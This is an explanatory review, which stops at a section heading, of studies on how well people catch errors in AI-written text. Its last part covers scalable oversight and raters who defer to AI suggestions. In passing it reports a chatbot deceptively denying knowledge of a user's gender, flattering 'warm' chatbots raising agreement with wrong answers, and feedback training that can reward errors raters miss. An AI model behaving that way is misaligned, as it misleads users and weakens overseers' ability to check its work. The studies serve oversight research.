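Usage records don't rely on people's memory, and some show people rejecting most of what AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs, which record each user's actions in a medical records system, to follow 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City. Between October 2023 and August 2024, they used 19.4% of the AI-written replies to patients' messages. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions.

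The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. The 19.4% usage rate presumably excludes those messages. If it included them, staff would have used a draft for nearly every reply they sent, but the study describes use as low.

Clinicians in the health systems that Hu and colleagues reviewed also used few of their AI-written drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that in real-world pilots clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use. These clinicians did not approve whatever they were shown, although surveys and experiments that focus on over-reliance can give the impression that professionals do.

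However, length and tone also influenced the choice, because doctors in the New York study preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. If errors were equally common in long and short drafts, a department that discarded 80% of its drafts only because they were too long would also discard about 80% of the faulty ones. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be about 80%, so its sensitivity would be zero. Patients would be safer than if staff sent every draft, but the remaining faulty drafts would get through.

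Audit logs also can't show whether staff read a draft before discarding it. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages. They probably spent some of that extra time on the drafts, but the increase doesn't show that they compared the drafts with the patient's record.

### Questions that users ask in a chat

Records of chatbot conversations include what users wrote, so they can show some doubts that a log of clicks would miss. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January for its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). A language model classified each conversation by whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

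In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to question the result:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 percentage points |
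| Checking facts | −3.7 percentage points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 percentage points |

Anthropic suggests three explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. They may care less about factual precision in these tasks, such as when designing a screen layout. Or they may check the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. This last possibility seriously limits any study of chat logs, because a user who confirms an answer in a textbook and then closes the chat leaves the same log as one who believed it without checking.

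The opposite mistake is also possible, because a user who questions a wrong answer in the chat may still accept it, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic also selected only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample leaves out people who ask one question and leave with the answer, who may be the least likely to check.

Interviews can reveal some of the checking that logs don't record. *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, draws on accounts Anthropic collected from 129 people who had registered for its courses on using AI. About half (51%) described comparing Claude's output with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, their own data, another person or a second AI system. Sixty-two people named something that made checking difficult. The most common difficulty was a lack of expertise in the subject, though the researchers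 had expected it to be time pressure.

Eighteen people described in detail an error they had missed, and half said it had changed how they worked. Some now require Claude to quote its source before it makes a recommendation, and others approve each step of a long task separately. These accounts support the idea that seeing errors leads people to check more, which the Romanian survey could not establish. But the participants were mostly experienced users who had volunteered to talk about their habits, and people tend to remember dramatic failures. Anthropic makes no claim about how common these habits are among all users.

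### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A reader can catch an invented case by searching for it in a legal database, which takes no legal judgment. When such a case reaches a judge, probably nobody on the side that filed it did even that search.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It listed 87 cases in May 2025, according to *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

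Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. In a British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of his 100 entries as people without a lawyer and 18% as lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use chatbots more often, for instance, or their opponents may check their citations more closely.

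People who are caught once may still not check properly the next time. In *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026), Mike Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more invented cases, though they had good reason by then to suspect the citations and could have checked them easily. One case can't show how often this happens.

### Why 2,334 cases give no failure rate

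An AI-invented citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone files it, the opponent or the judge notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover all fake citations in court filings. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, many decisions by American state trial courts never reach a searchable database. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

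Even a complete count of cases would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people filed over the same period. If they filed a million, 2,334 cases would be about 0.2% of the total, but if they filed 50,000, it would be nearly 5%.

Neither percentage would measure how well people check. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many drafts contained an invented case before anyone reviewed them. A lawyer who finds an invented case deletes it, which leaves no public record. A thousand exposed failures could remain after people caught 99% of the invented cases, or after they caught hardly any.

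Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 by a little over halfway through the fourth. According to Robert, Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, people may be checking no more than before. Of the total, Charlotin said, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

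The count also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. A court can establish that a case does not exist, but a brief that cites a real case for a point it doesn't quite support may pass without comment. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Better tools may therefore produce fewer fake cases but leave reviewers with errors that are harder to find.

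### Reported and observed checking

People say they do a good deal of checking, but in experiments they miss most planted errors. The Romanian staff said they checked 70% of drafts line by line, while the average doctor in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two-thirds of the errors. Both results can be true, because they come from different people and tasks, and a doctor can make a real effort to check a draft and still miss its errors.

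Zheng and colleagues' experiment allows a better comparison because it measured reported habits and error detection in the same people. Most participants said they routinely checked details when using AI, yet the group pointed out only about a third of the errors. This is a reason to doubt people's general statements about their checking habits, although the question was about daily life and the errors were in an experiment.

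Survey answers would be easier to trust if the questions were about a particular document and a particular action. For example, a doctor can remember whether she opened the recording before she signed this morning's note, and researchers can check her answer against the software's records. If she is asked only whether she verifies AI notes, she may describe the kind of professional she wants to be. She is also more likely to answer honestly if her employer won't see her reply.

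Researchers would then need to test the answers against the documents. Stoiacovici and colleagues propose having independent reviewers examine whether clinicians who report checking more leave fewer errors and omissions in the final record. The reviewers should also look at the AI's original draft, since it may have had few errors to begin with.

Self-reports could be useful even if they are inflated. Suppose a hospital surveys 500 clinicians and audits 50 of them. If the 50 say they check 70% of their drafts but check only 35%, the hospital can assume that the other 450 exaggerate by a similar amount. If those who claim to check the most also correct the most errors, the hospital can still use the survey to identify the departments where checking is weakest.

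## Why do readers miss errors, and what makes them check more closely?

People often skip a check because they expect that it isn't worth the effort. In the Romanian survey, staff left about 30% of their drafts without a line-by-line check, and some may have chosen those drafts sensibly. Other readers check and still miss errors, perhaps because errors are rare or because the answer sounds friendly and certain. Each of these causes suggests a remedy. Researchers have tested several, but they rarely counted the errors people caught.

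### The cost of a check

In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, describes a "verification burden". This is the time and mental energy people spend working out whether an AI answer is accurate and suitable.

Part of the burden of checking is mental. Someone writing a letter usually knows when it is finished, but someone checking one has no obvious point at which to stop, because she doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Checking also takes time, and finding an error adds more, because she then has to correct the text and check it again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the correction took more work. It can also be discouraging to spend an hour checking and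 find nothing wrong.

Checking is less worthwhile when errors are rare. Suppose a check takes two minutes, 5% of texts contain an error, and a check finds half of the errors. One check in 40 then finds an error (5% × 50% = 2.5%), so a reviewer spends an average of 80 minutes checking for every error she finds. Checking saves time only if a missed error would waste more than 80 minutes. If only 1% of texts contain an error, one check in 200 finds one, and the threshold rises to 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours.

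Few mistakes in an internal email waste 80 minutes of anyone's time, but a wrong dose in a discharge letter can do far more harm. Someone who reasonably skims her emails can therefore still be wrong to skim her discharge letters. As AI systems improve, she will have good reason to check fewer texts, although each remaining error will do as much harm as before.

The calculation assumes that the person who checks the text is also the one harmed by its errors. A doctor who skips a two-minute check saves her own time, while her patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong dose. She may therefore check too little even if she judges the risk of an error correctly. The calculation also leaves out the time she needs to make corrections and the chance that she will mistakenly change a sentence that was right.

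Making checks quicker can help a lot. If the reviewer needed 30 seconds instead of two minutes, the 80-minute threshold would fall to 20 minutes. If she still needed two minutes but found 80% of the errors instead of 50%, it would fall only to 50 minutes.

Lawyers have less freedom to skip checks, because they have a duty not to mislead the court. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the checking this duty requires often cancels the time AI saves them. For example, a chatbot might save a lawyer an hour on a brief with 30 citations, but if each citation takes two minutes to look up, the hour is gone. Yuvaraj did not measure how long lawyers spend on checks. His argument is most convincing for documents in which every statement has to be right, and less convincing if the lawyer would have needed to read the same cases anyway. Feigh is more cautious, and writes that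 existing studies don't establish a universal verification "tax".

### Paying people to be right

If people skip checks because mistakes have few consequences for them, they should be more careful when mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this as part of five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see an answer from a language model, and the researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

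In the first two experiments, which offered no money for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with access to AI declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for saying they didn't know. The table compares their answers with those of people who had no money at stake.

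| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| 3 | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| 4 | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Financial incentives made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, and made them ask for advice less often where asking was optional. In experiment 3, they asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But even with incentives, they said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI, including in experiment 4, where the advice appeared automatically.

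Under these rules, people lose money on average when their answers are more likely to be wrong than right. In experiment 3, participants with AI and money at stake answered about 76% of the questions incorrectly and 16% correctly, losing about six cents a question. They probably didn't expect to lose money. In experiment 2, people with money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 with access to AI and at 38 without it. Someone who is 74% sure would expect to make money by answering. The payments gave people a reason to be careful, but most still believed they knew the answer.

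Because the advice was nearly always wrong, people who used it less would score better even if their judgement was no better. If the AI had usually been right, the same payments might have made people less accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked anything up, so the experiments show that money reduced reliance on AI but not that it increased verification. Ten cents is also a small incentive. A doctor who could lose her licence has a much stronger one, although she may not think about that risk with every note.

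Fahn and Li propose that firms reward people for catching subtle errors, because managers rarely see the work of checking. They have not tested the idea. A firm that paid reviewers for every flagged sentence would encourage them to flag correct ones too, so it would need to count false alarms against them, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with wrong answers.

### Rare errors

Readers may also miss errors because errors are rare. Feigh compares AI review to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there. This prevalence effect can occur even if people remain just as good at telling a threat from a harmless object.

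In the model of sensitivity and response bias, a reviewer who tries to make as few wrong decisions as possible will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Suppose she has a sensitivity of 1.5 and counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If half of the sentences are wrong, her best threshold for flagging a sentence catches 77% of the errors and wrongly flags 23% of the correct sentences. If only 10% are wrong, her best threshold is much higher. She then flags only about 1% of the correct sentences, but she catches only 24% of the errors. She still makes fewer wrong decisions than she would have with the old threshold.

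Real reviewers probably don't adjust this far, and they shouldn't if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. The example shows why a low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are lazy or unskilled.

Nobody seems to have tested the prevalence effect directly on AI-written text. In the experiment with diagrams, Anthis and colleagues varied how often an AI tool made mistakes, but they measured how much people kept using the tool, not what share of its mistakes they caught. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving every reader the same planted error and varying how many of the other passages were wrong. They would also have to count false alarms to tell whether readers' sensitivity had changed or only their threshold.

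The closest evidence comes from computer code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed, and sometimes contained a "silent" defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With only 11 cases, the true rate after an intervening correct task could be as high as 40%. Still, the result suggests that a visible failure may make people check more closely only for a short time.

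Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom used it for writing. One described examining a tool's work at first, then handing tasks over once it was doing well and becoming "mindless". Another said that an invented article in an AI answer "snapped me out of it". Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) similarly predicts that people might stop checking facts once AI is accurate often enough. By the calculation above, that would be partly a sensible response to better systems.

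An employer could plant known errors in the drafts that reviewers see, so that errors don't become too rare, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The employer could also measure what share of the planted errors reviewers catch. But this would add to reviewers' work, and software would have to remove every planted error before a draft went out. It is unknown whether reviewers of text would catch more real errors as a result.

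### Friendly answers and long explanations

An answer's tone can make people more likely to agree with it. Yazan and colleagues gave each of 199 participants either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one rewrote the neutral one's answers with emojis and emotional words but kept the facts the same. It began with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot was wrong on half of them.

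The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. A person with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one. Warmth had no clear effect on whether people consulted other sources. It also had no clear effect on their accuracy, perhaps because some people who rejected the chatbot's answer chose another wrong one.

Yazan and colleagues found that warmth raised the odds of people agreeing with a chatbot's wrong answers by a factor of 2.1 and with its correct answers by a factor of 1.9. They stress that only the first effect was statistically significant, but the second narrowly missed significance. The simplest reading is that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Clarifying questions had a similar effect in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. A neutral tone might therefore make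 people reject more of an AI's wrong answers, but probably more of its correct ones too.

Explanations can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with language models' answers and explanations, then asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Few participants knew much about the subjects. When they read the models' usual explanations, they consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

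The amount of overestimation would probably differ for today's chatbots. The three models are now old, and they were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions because the researchers deliberately chose ones on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high. People used to better answers had some reason to expect more. The effect of length is harder to explain this way, because that effect appeared when the researchers varied the explanations of the same models' answers.

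*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and citations strongly influenced how people evaluated AI answers and could hide factual errors. Both are poor clues to accuracy because a language model can produce them whether or not its statement is true.

### Telling readers how sure the model is

A language model may sound equally confident in its right and wrong answers, even when the probabilities it calculates give some indication of which ones are doubtful. On a multiple-choice question, the model calculates a probability for each option before it answers. Steyvers and colleagues used the probability of the chosen option as a measure of the model's confidence. For questions without fixed options, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

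Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) worded a model's explanations to express different levels of confidence. Low-confidence explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is A", while medium- and high-confidence ones used "somewhat sure" and "sure". People's estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct closely followed this wording. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people overestimated the answers' accuracy less and could better tell which ones were likely to be correct.

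This is more useful than a general fall in trust. A warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to doubt. Uncertainty wording can direct readers to the doubtful answers, so they can check a few answers instead of all of them. If 1% of all answers are wrong, a two-minute check that finds half of the errors is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than 400 minutes. If 10% of the "not sure" answers are wrong, the threshold for those answers is 40 minutes.

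The wording is only as reliable as the model's confidence. If the model has high confidence in a false statement, the wording will express certainty, and a reader who has learned to trust it will be less likely to check. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judged the likelihood that an answer was correct, but not whether they then looked anything up. A single answer is also simpler than a page of text, where one doubtful date may appear among twenty reliable statements. The expression of doubt would have to apply to the date alone, and a page full of "perhaps" would be tiring to read.

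### Source links and source passages

A link to a source makes checking quicker only if the reader opens it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot always gave working links with its answers, but these made up only 1% of the pages participants visited, excluding AI tools. Participants mostly used web search instead. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

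Visiting more of these pages had no clear link with accuracy. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues had looked for questions on which online sources conflicted or were easy to misread. For example, the chatbot might say that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Many websites make the same claim, but the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants often treated one page that agreed with the chatbot as enough confirmation. On an easier question, the same quick search might have exposed the error.

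Placing the relevant passage next to the claim saves the reader from having to search for it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. Some saw passages retrieved by software, some saw a language model's explanation, and others had no help. Both kinds of help led people to judge more claims correctly, and those with explanations were significantly faster. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those with no help.

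The retrieved passages take more time to read, but they let people judge the evidence for themselves instead of accepting a model's conclusion. Even so, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study sometimes gave up a correct answer because a cited passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one. A passage also helps only if it contains the fact the reader needs to check, so the sources in Zheng and colleagues' study could not reveal where the AI's output broke the user's own requirements.

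### Highlighted passages

Highlighting shows reviewers where to look. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested it in a field experiment with 140 Accenture research professionals. According to Fortune (2024), the participants had 70 hours to write and submit two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output. They saw the output with different amounts of highlighting, which marked text as correct, possibly wrong, or incomplete.

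The highlighting could also show omissions, which are hard to notice by reading. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, anything from the prompt that the output left out appeared in blue below the output. Reviewers therefore didn't need to remember what was missing.

The researchers report that highlighting made the summaries more accurate without significantly increasing the time people needed. But too much highlighting slowed people down. MIT Sloan reports that two kinds of highlighting gave the best balance of accuracy and speed.

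This evidence is unusually relevant because professionals worked with AI text on a task like their own. But the highlighting tool was hypothetical, and people helped choose what to highlight. A real tool would overlook some errors and mark some correct sentences. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers also left some errors unmarked on purpose to see how people treated text without highlights. This test is important because a reviewer who gets used to good highlights may stop reading everything else. If a tool marked 80% of the errors and she caught only those, she would do very well on average but miss every error the tool missed.

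### Forming a view first

Someone who sees the AI's answer first may just look for reasons to agree with it. So researchers sometimes require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a form of "cognitive forcing". Columbia DBMI describes research that supports this idea. Feigh also cites a review of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced better than what they had only read.

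The idea failed in a recent medical trial that did not involve text. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's classification before hearing each sound. The other half classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

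The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. The researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture on the screen for the last ten, as a further sign that something was wrong.

| | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
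|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' accuracy, both groups | 81% | 58% |
| Those who saw the AI's answer first | – | 65% |
| Those who formed a view first | – | 52% |

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not protect people. In the last block, participants who did so scored 13 percentage points lower than the others. That gap alone could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that the method did not help than that it did harm. The participants were about as accurate in their first answers at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but they often gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

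Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that answered first, participants lost confidence in their own initial judgements sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said they had noticed the AI getting worse when asked an open-ended question, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

The result may not carry over to text. Participants had nothing to look up about a heart sound, so those who disagreed with the AI could only listen again or watch the recording. A doctor who disagrees with an AI note may be able to settle the disagreement by opening the recording of the visit. She could also form a view without writing the whole note, by listing the patient's drugs and main complaint before she reads the draft. But this hasn't been shown to work, and writing a longer list would use up the time the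 draft was supposed to save.

### Assistants that respond to gaze

An assistant that tracks a reader's eyes could in theory detect when the reader skips a sentence or struggles with one. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, built such an assistant. Readers wore glasses that filmed the page and tracked their eyes. Twice a second, software sent a language model an image with a red dot where the reader was looking, and the model identified the word there. After the reader finished, the model examined the whole sequence for signs of difficulty, such as going back to the same phrase. A voice assistant then used this analysis to offer help.

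Thirty-six people read one Wikipedia passage with a gaze-aware assistant and another with an assistant that had access to the text but not their gaze. They remembered significantly more facts with the gaze-aware assistant and spoke fewer words to it. They also rated its analysis of their reading as more accurate, although some described problems when it misinterpreted their gaze.

The experiment tested memory and understanding, using passages with no planted errors. A reader who remembers a text better may also remember its mistakes better. No published evidence yet seems to show that a gaze-aware assistant helps people detect errors.

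An assistant that waited for signs of confusion would also fail to flag many important errors. Like the proofreaders who missed a repeated "the", people who believe a false statement may show no sign of difficulty when they read it.

It might be easier to detect that a reader has skipped the medication list and remind her to read it before she signs. An eye tracker would only have to identify which section she was looking at, not infer what she was thinking. The reminder would not help her catch errors she had already read and believed. Employees may also object to a device that records where they look all day.

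### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports them for people reviewing text, so a large experiment on a different task counts for less than a smaller one on correcting AI drafts.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highlight likely errors | Professionals wrote more accurate summaries | A person or tool must find the errors first |
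| 2. Show source passages | People judged more claims correctly | Reading time, and passages that only seem to fit |
| 3. Word uncertainty to match the model's confidence | People could better tell right answers from wrong ones | False reassurance when the model is sure but wrong |
| 4. Reward accuracy and penalise mistakes | People followed less wrong advice | They may also follow less good advice |
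| 5. Use a neutral tone | People agreed with fewer wrong answers in one experiment | They may agree with fewer right ones |
| 6. Form a view first | Mixed results, none from reviewing drafts | Much of the time that AI saves |
| 7. Add source links | Few people opened them in one experiment | Little, if the links work |
| 8. Plant known errors in the work | No test on AI text | Extra work, and the risk of leaving one in |
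| 9. Respond to the reader's gaze | Better memory, no test of error detection | Equipment and privacy |

The top three entries in the table all help people decide which statements to doubt or what to compare them with. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on rewards were by far the largest, but rewards rank lower because participants could do well simply by ignoring the AI. AI labels and slower reading are not in the table because neither clearly improved readers' ability to tell errors from correct statements in Flores Cruz's experiments.

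Remedies that make people more suspicious of AI text in general can also make them doubt correct statements, which are most of what a good AI system writes. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. When this belief was one standard deviation stronger, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high if the chatbot was wrong, but nearly 80% lower if it was right. The belief did not necessarily cause these differences, because some people may have decided that a question was hard only after finding a source that disagreed with the chatbot.

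Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 AI-written statements, 50 of them wrong. She flags half of the wrong statements and 10% of the correct ones, so she catches 25 errors and raises 95 false alarms. After a warning from her employer, she flags 70% of the wrong statements and 20% of the correct ones. She now catches 35 errors and raises 190 false alarms, but she is barely better at telling wrong statements from correct ones.

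With the warning, she catches ten more errors but also flags another 95 correct statements, which the organisation loses if she deletes everything she flags. If she instead spends two minutes looking up each of the 105 additional statements, she needs another 210 minutes, or 21 for each extra error. That much checking is worthwhile for drug doses but not for notes from a staff meeting.

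## Do AI assistants help people catch AI errors?

Companies have tried giving reviewers a second AI system to do part of the checking. In experiments, these assistants have sometimes made people more accurate overall. But people who see an AI's suggested answer often correct fewer of its errors than people who work alone.

AI companies want assistants that help people catch errors, partly because training a chatbot on people's ratings can reward errors the raters miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate program learns to predict those ratings, and the company then trains the chatbot to write answers with high predicted ratings.

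Raters' work also gets harder as AI output grows longer and more complex. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's contractors typically needed about 50 minutes to review one chatbot answer containing code. Researchers call the use of AI to help people judge AI output "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight".

### Suggested answers and subtasks

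*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of help for raters, suggested answers and subtasks. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether an AI system's last message in a conversation was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Others were factual questions or reasoning puzzles. For each item, three raters worked alone and three used each form of help. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

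The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers to each item, with a short reason for each answer. Raters saw the suggestions in random order, without the model's confidence, and then gave their own answer. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing alternatives would help raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong.

For the subtasks, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, took the rater through several steps:

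1. It stated the aim of the task and divided it into smaller questions.
2. It answered each question several times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence.
3. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the rest for the rater.
4. It either divided the unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

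Neither method changed overall accuracy much, but both groups with assistance did far worse on the items that the assisting model got wrong.

| | No assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| All items, suggested answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong, suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong, subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

"Wrong" here describes the answer the model gave when the researchers asked it separately, which may differ from what a rater saw.

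### What the average hides

Raters with suggested answers averaged 61.7% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for raters without them. The difference is small because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the 65.3% of items that Sonnet answered correctly on its own, raters with suggested answers were 7.3 percentage points more accurate, which added 4.8 points to their average (65.3% × 7.3). On the remaining 34.7%, they were 16.1 points less accurate, which subtracted 5.6 points (34.7% × 16.1).

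The same figures per 1,000 items show how many correct answers people gained and lost:

| | Right without assistance | Right with suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| 653 items Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 items Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 617 |

The loss matters more than the gain for oversight, because a company that uses Sonnet already has the model's answers and learns little when a person agrees with a correct one. It benefits when a person is right and Sonnet is wrong, and those cases fell by 44%, from 127 to 71. Someone who copied every Sonnet answer would be right 65.3% of the time, more often than any of the three groups of raters, but would never correct an error.

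With subtasks, average accuracy rose even though raters corrected fewer of Gemini's errors. Gemini was right on about 63.4% of the items, and the raters it helped were 11.5 points more accurate on those, which added 7.3 points to the average. They were 14.4 points less accurate on the other 36.6%, which subtracted 5.3 points. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would see a two-point improvement and might adopt the method.

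Fewer corrections also leave less to gain from combining people with AI. If someone could always choose correctly between Sonnet's answers and those of the unassisted raters, the combined answers would be right on 78.0% of the items. With the raters who saw suggested answers, that maximum drops to about 72%. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answer to choose. Shi and colleagues tried rules that choose between a person's answer and the model's based on the confidence of each. Across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the people or the model, whichever was more accurate.

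### Why alternatives didn't help

When Sonnet favoured a wrong answer, raters rarely picked the right one from the list. On the deception items, only 11% of the listed answers they chose were right. The list had at most three answers, so they would have done better by picking at random. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so the reasons it gave probably persuaded them.

In one conversation, a chatbot's answer about eating disorders assumed the user was male, but the chatbot then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked alone judged the denial deceptive, which matches the dataset's label. Three other raters saw suggested answers arguing that the denial was deceptive and that it was truthful. Sonnet rated the truthful reading far more likely, and two of these three raters said the message was not deceptive.

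Shi and colleagues designed the subtasks to leave the uncertain parts of each item to raters. But on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. The subtasks also sometimes led raters away from a correct answer. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director when asked directly, but three raters who started from different pre-filled facts each named a different wrong director.

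### Where assistance helped

Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, which were drawn from laws and medical sources. On the 58 questions the researchers set aside for testing, raters working alone scored 37.9% and Sonnet scored 84.5%. People who know little about a subject gain by adopting the answers of a model that is accurate on it.

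On a set of factual questions, by contrast, raters with suggested answers were 26.3 points less accurate. Sonnet wrote the suggestions without web search, so it probably suggested more wrong answers than the search-enabled version that Shi and colleagues used for comparison.

Raters' accuracy on dangerous plans for the household robot fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters with assistance therefore approved more plans of both kinds. The assistance seems to have made people less ready to object, more than it made them better at telling safe plans from dangerous ones.

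Shi and colleagues caution that all these comparisons are observational. They collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies and can't confirm from their records that they assigned raters at random. On the robot tasks, 11 people worked without help and 43 worked through subtasks, so a few unusually careful people among the 11 could have raised the unassisted score. Each model also provided only one kind of help, so a difference between the methods may instead be a difference between Sonnet and Gemini.

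However, a difference in skill between the groups is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Less skilled raters should do worse on every kind of item, but assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. We would expect this if they moved towards the model's answers.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, found no such loss. When people saw two suggested answers to questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. People rarely answered these questions correctly on their own, so they had few right answers to give up. Splitting the task into smaller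 questions failed on the deception items, probably because those questions asked what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was behaving deceptively.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

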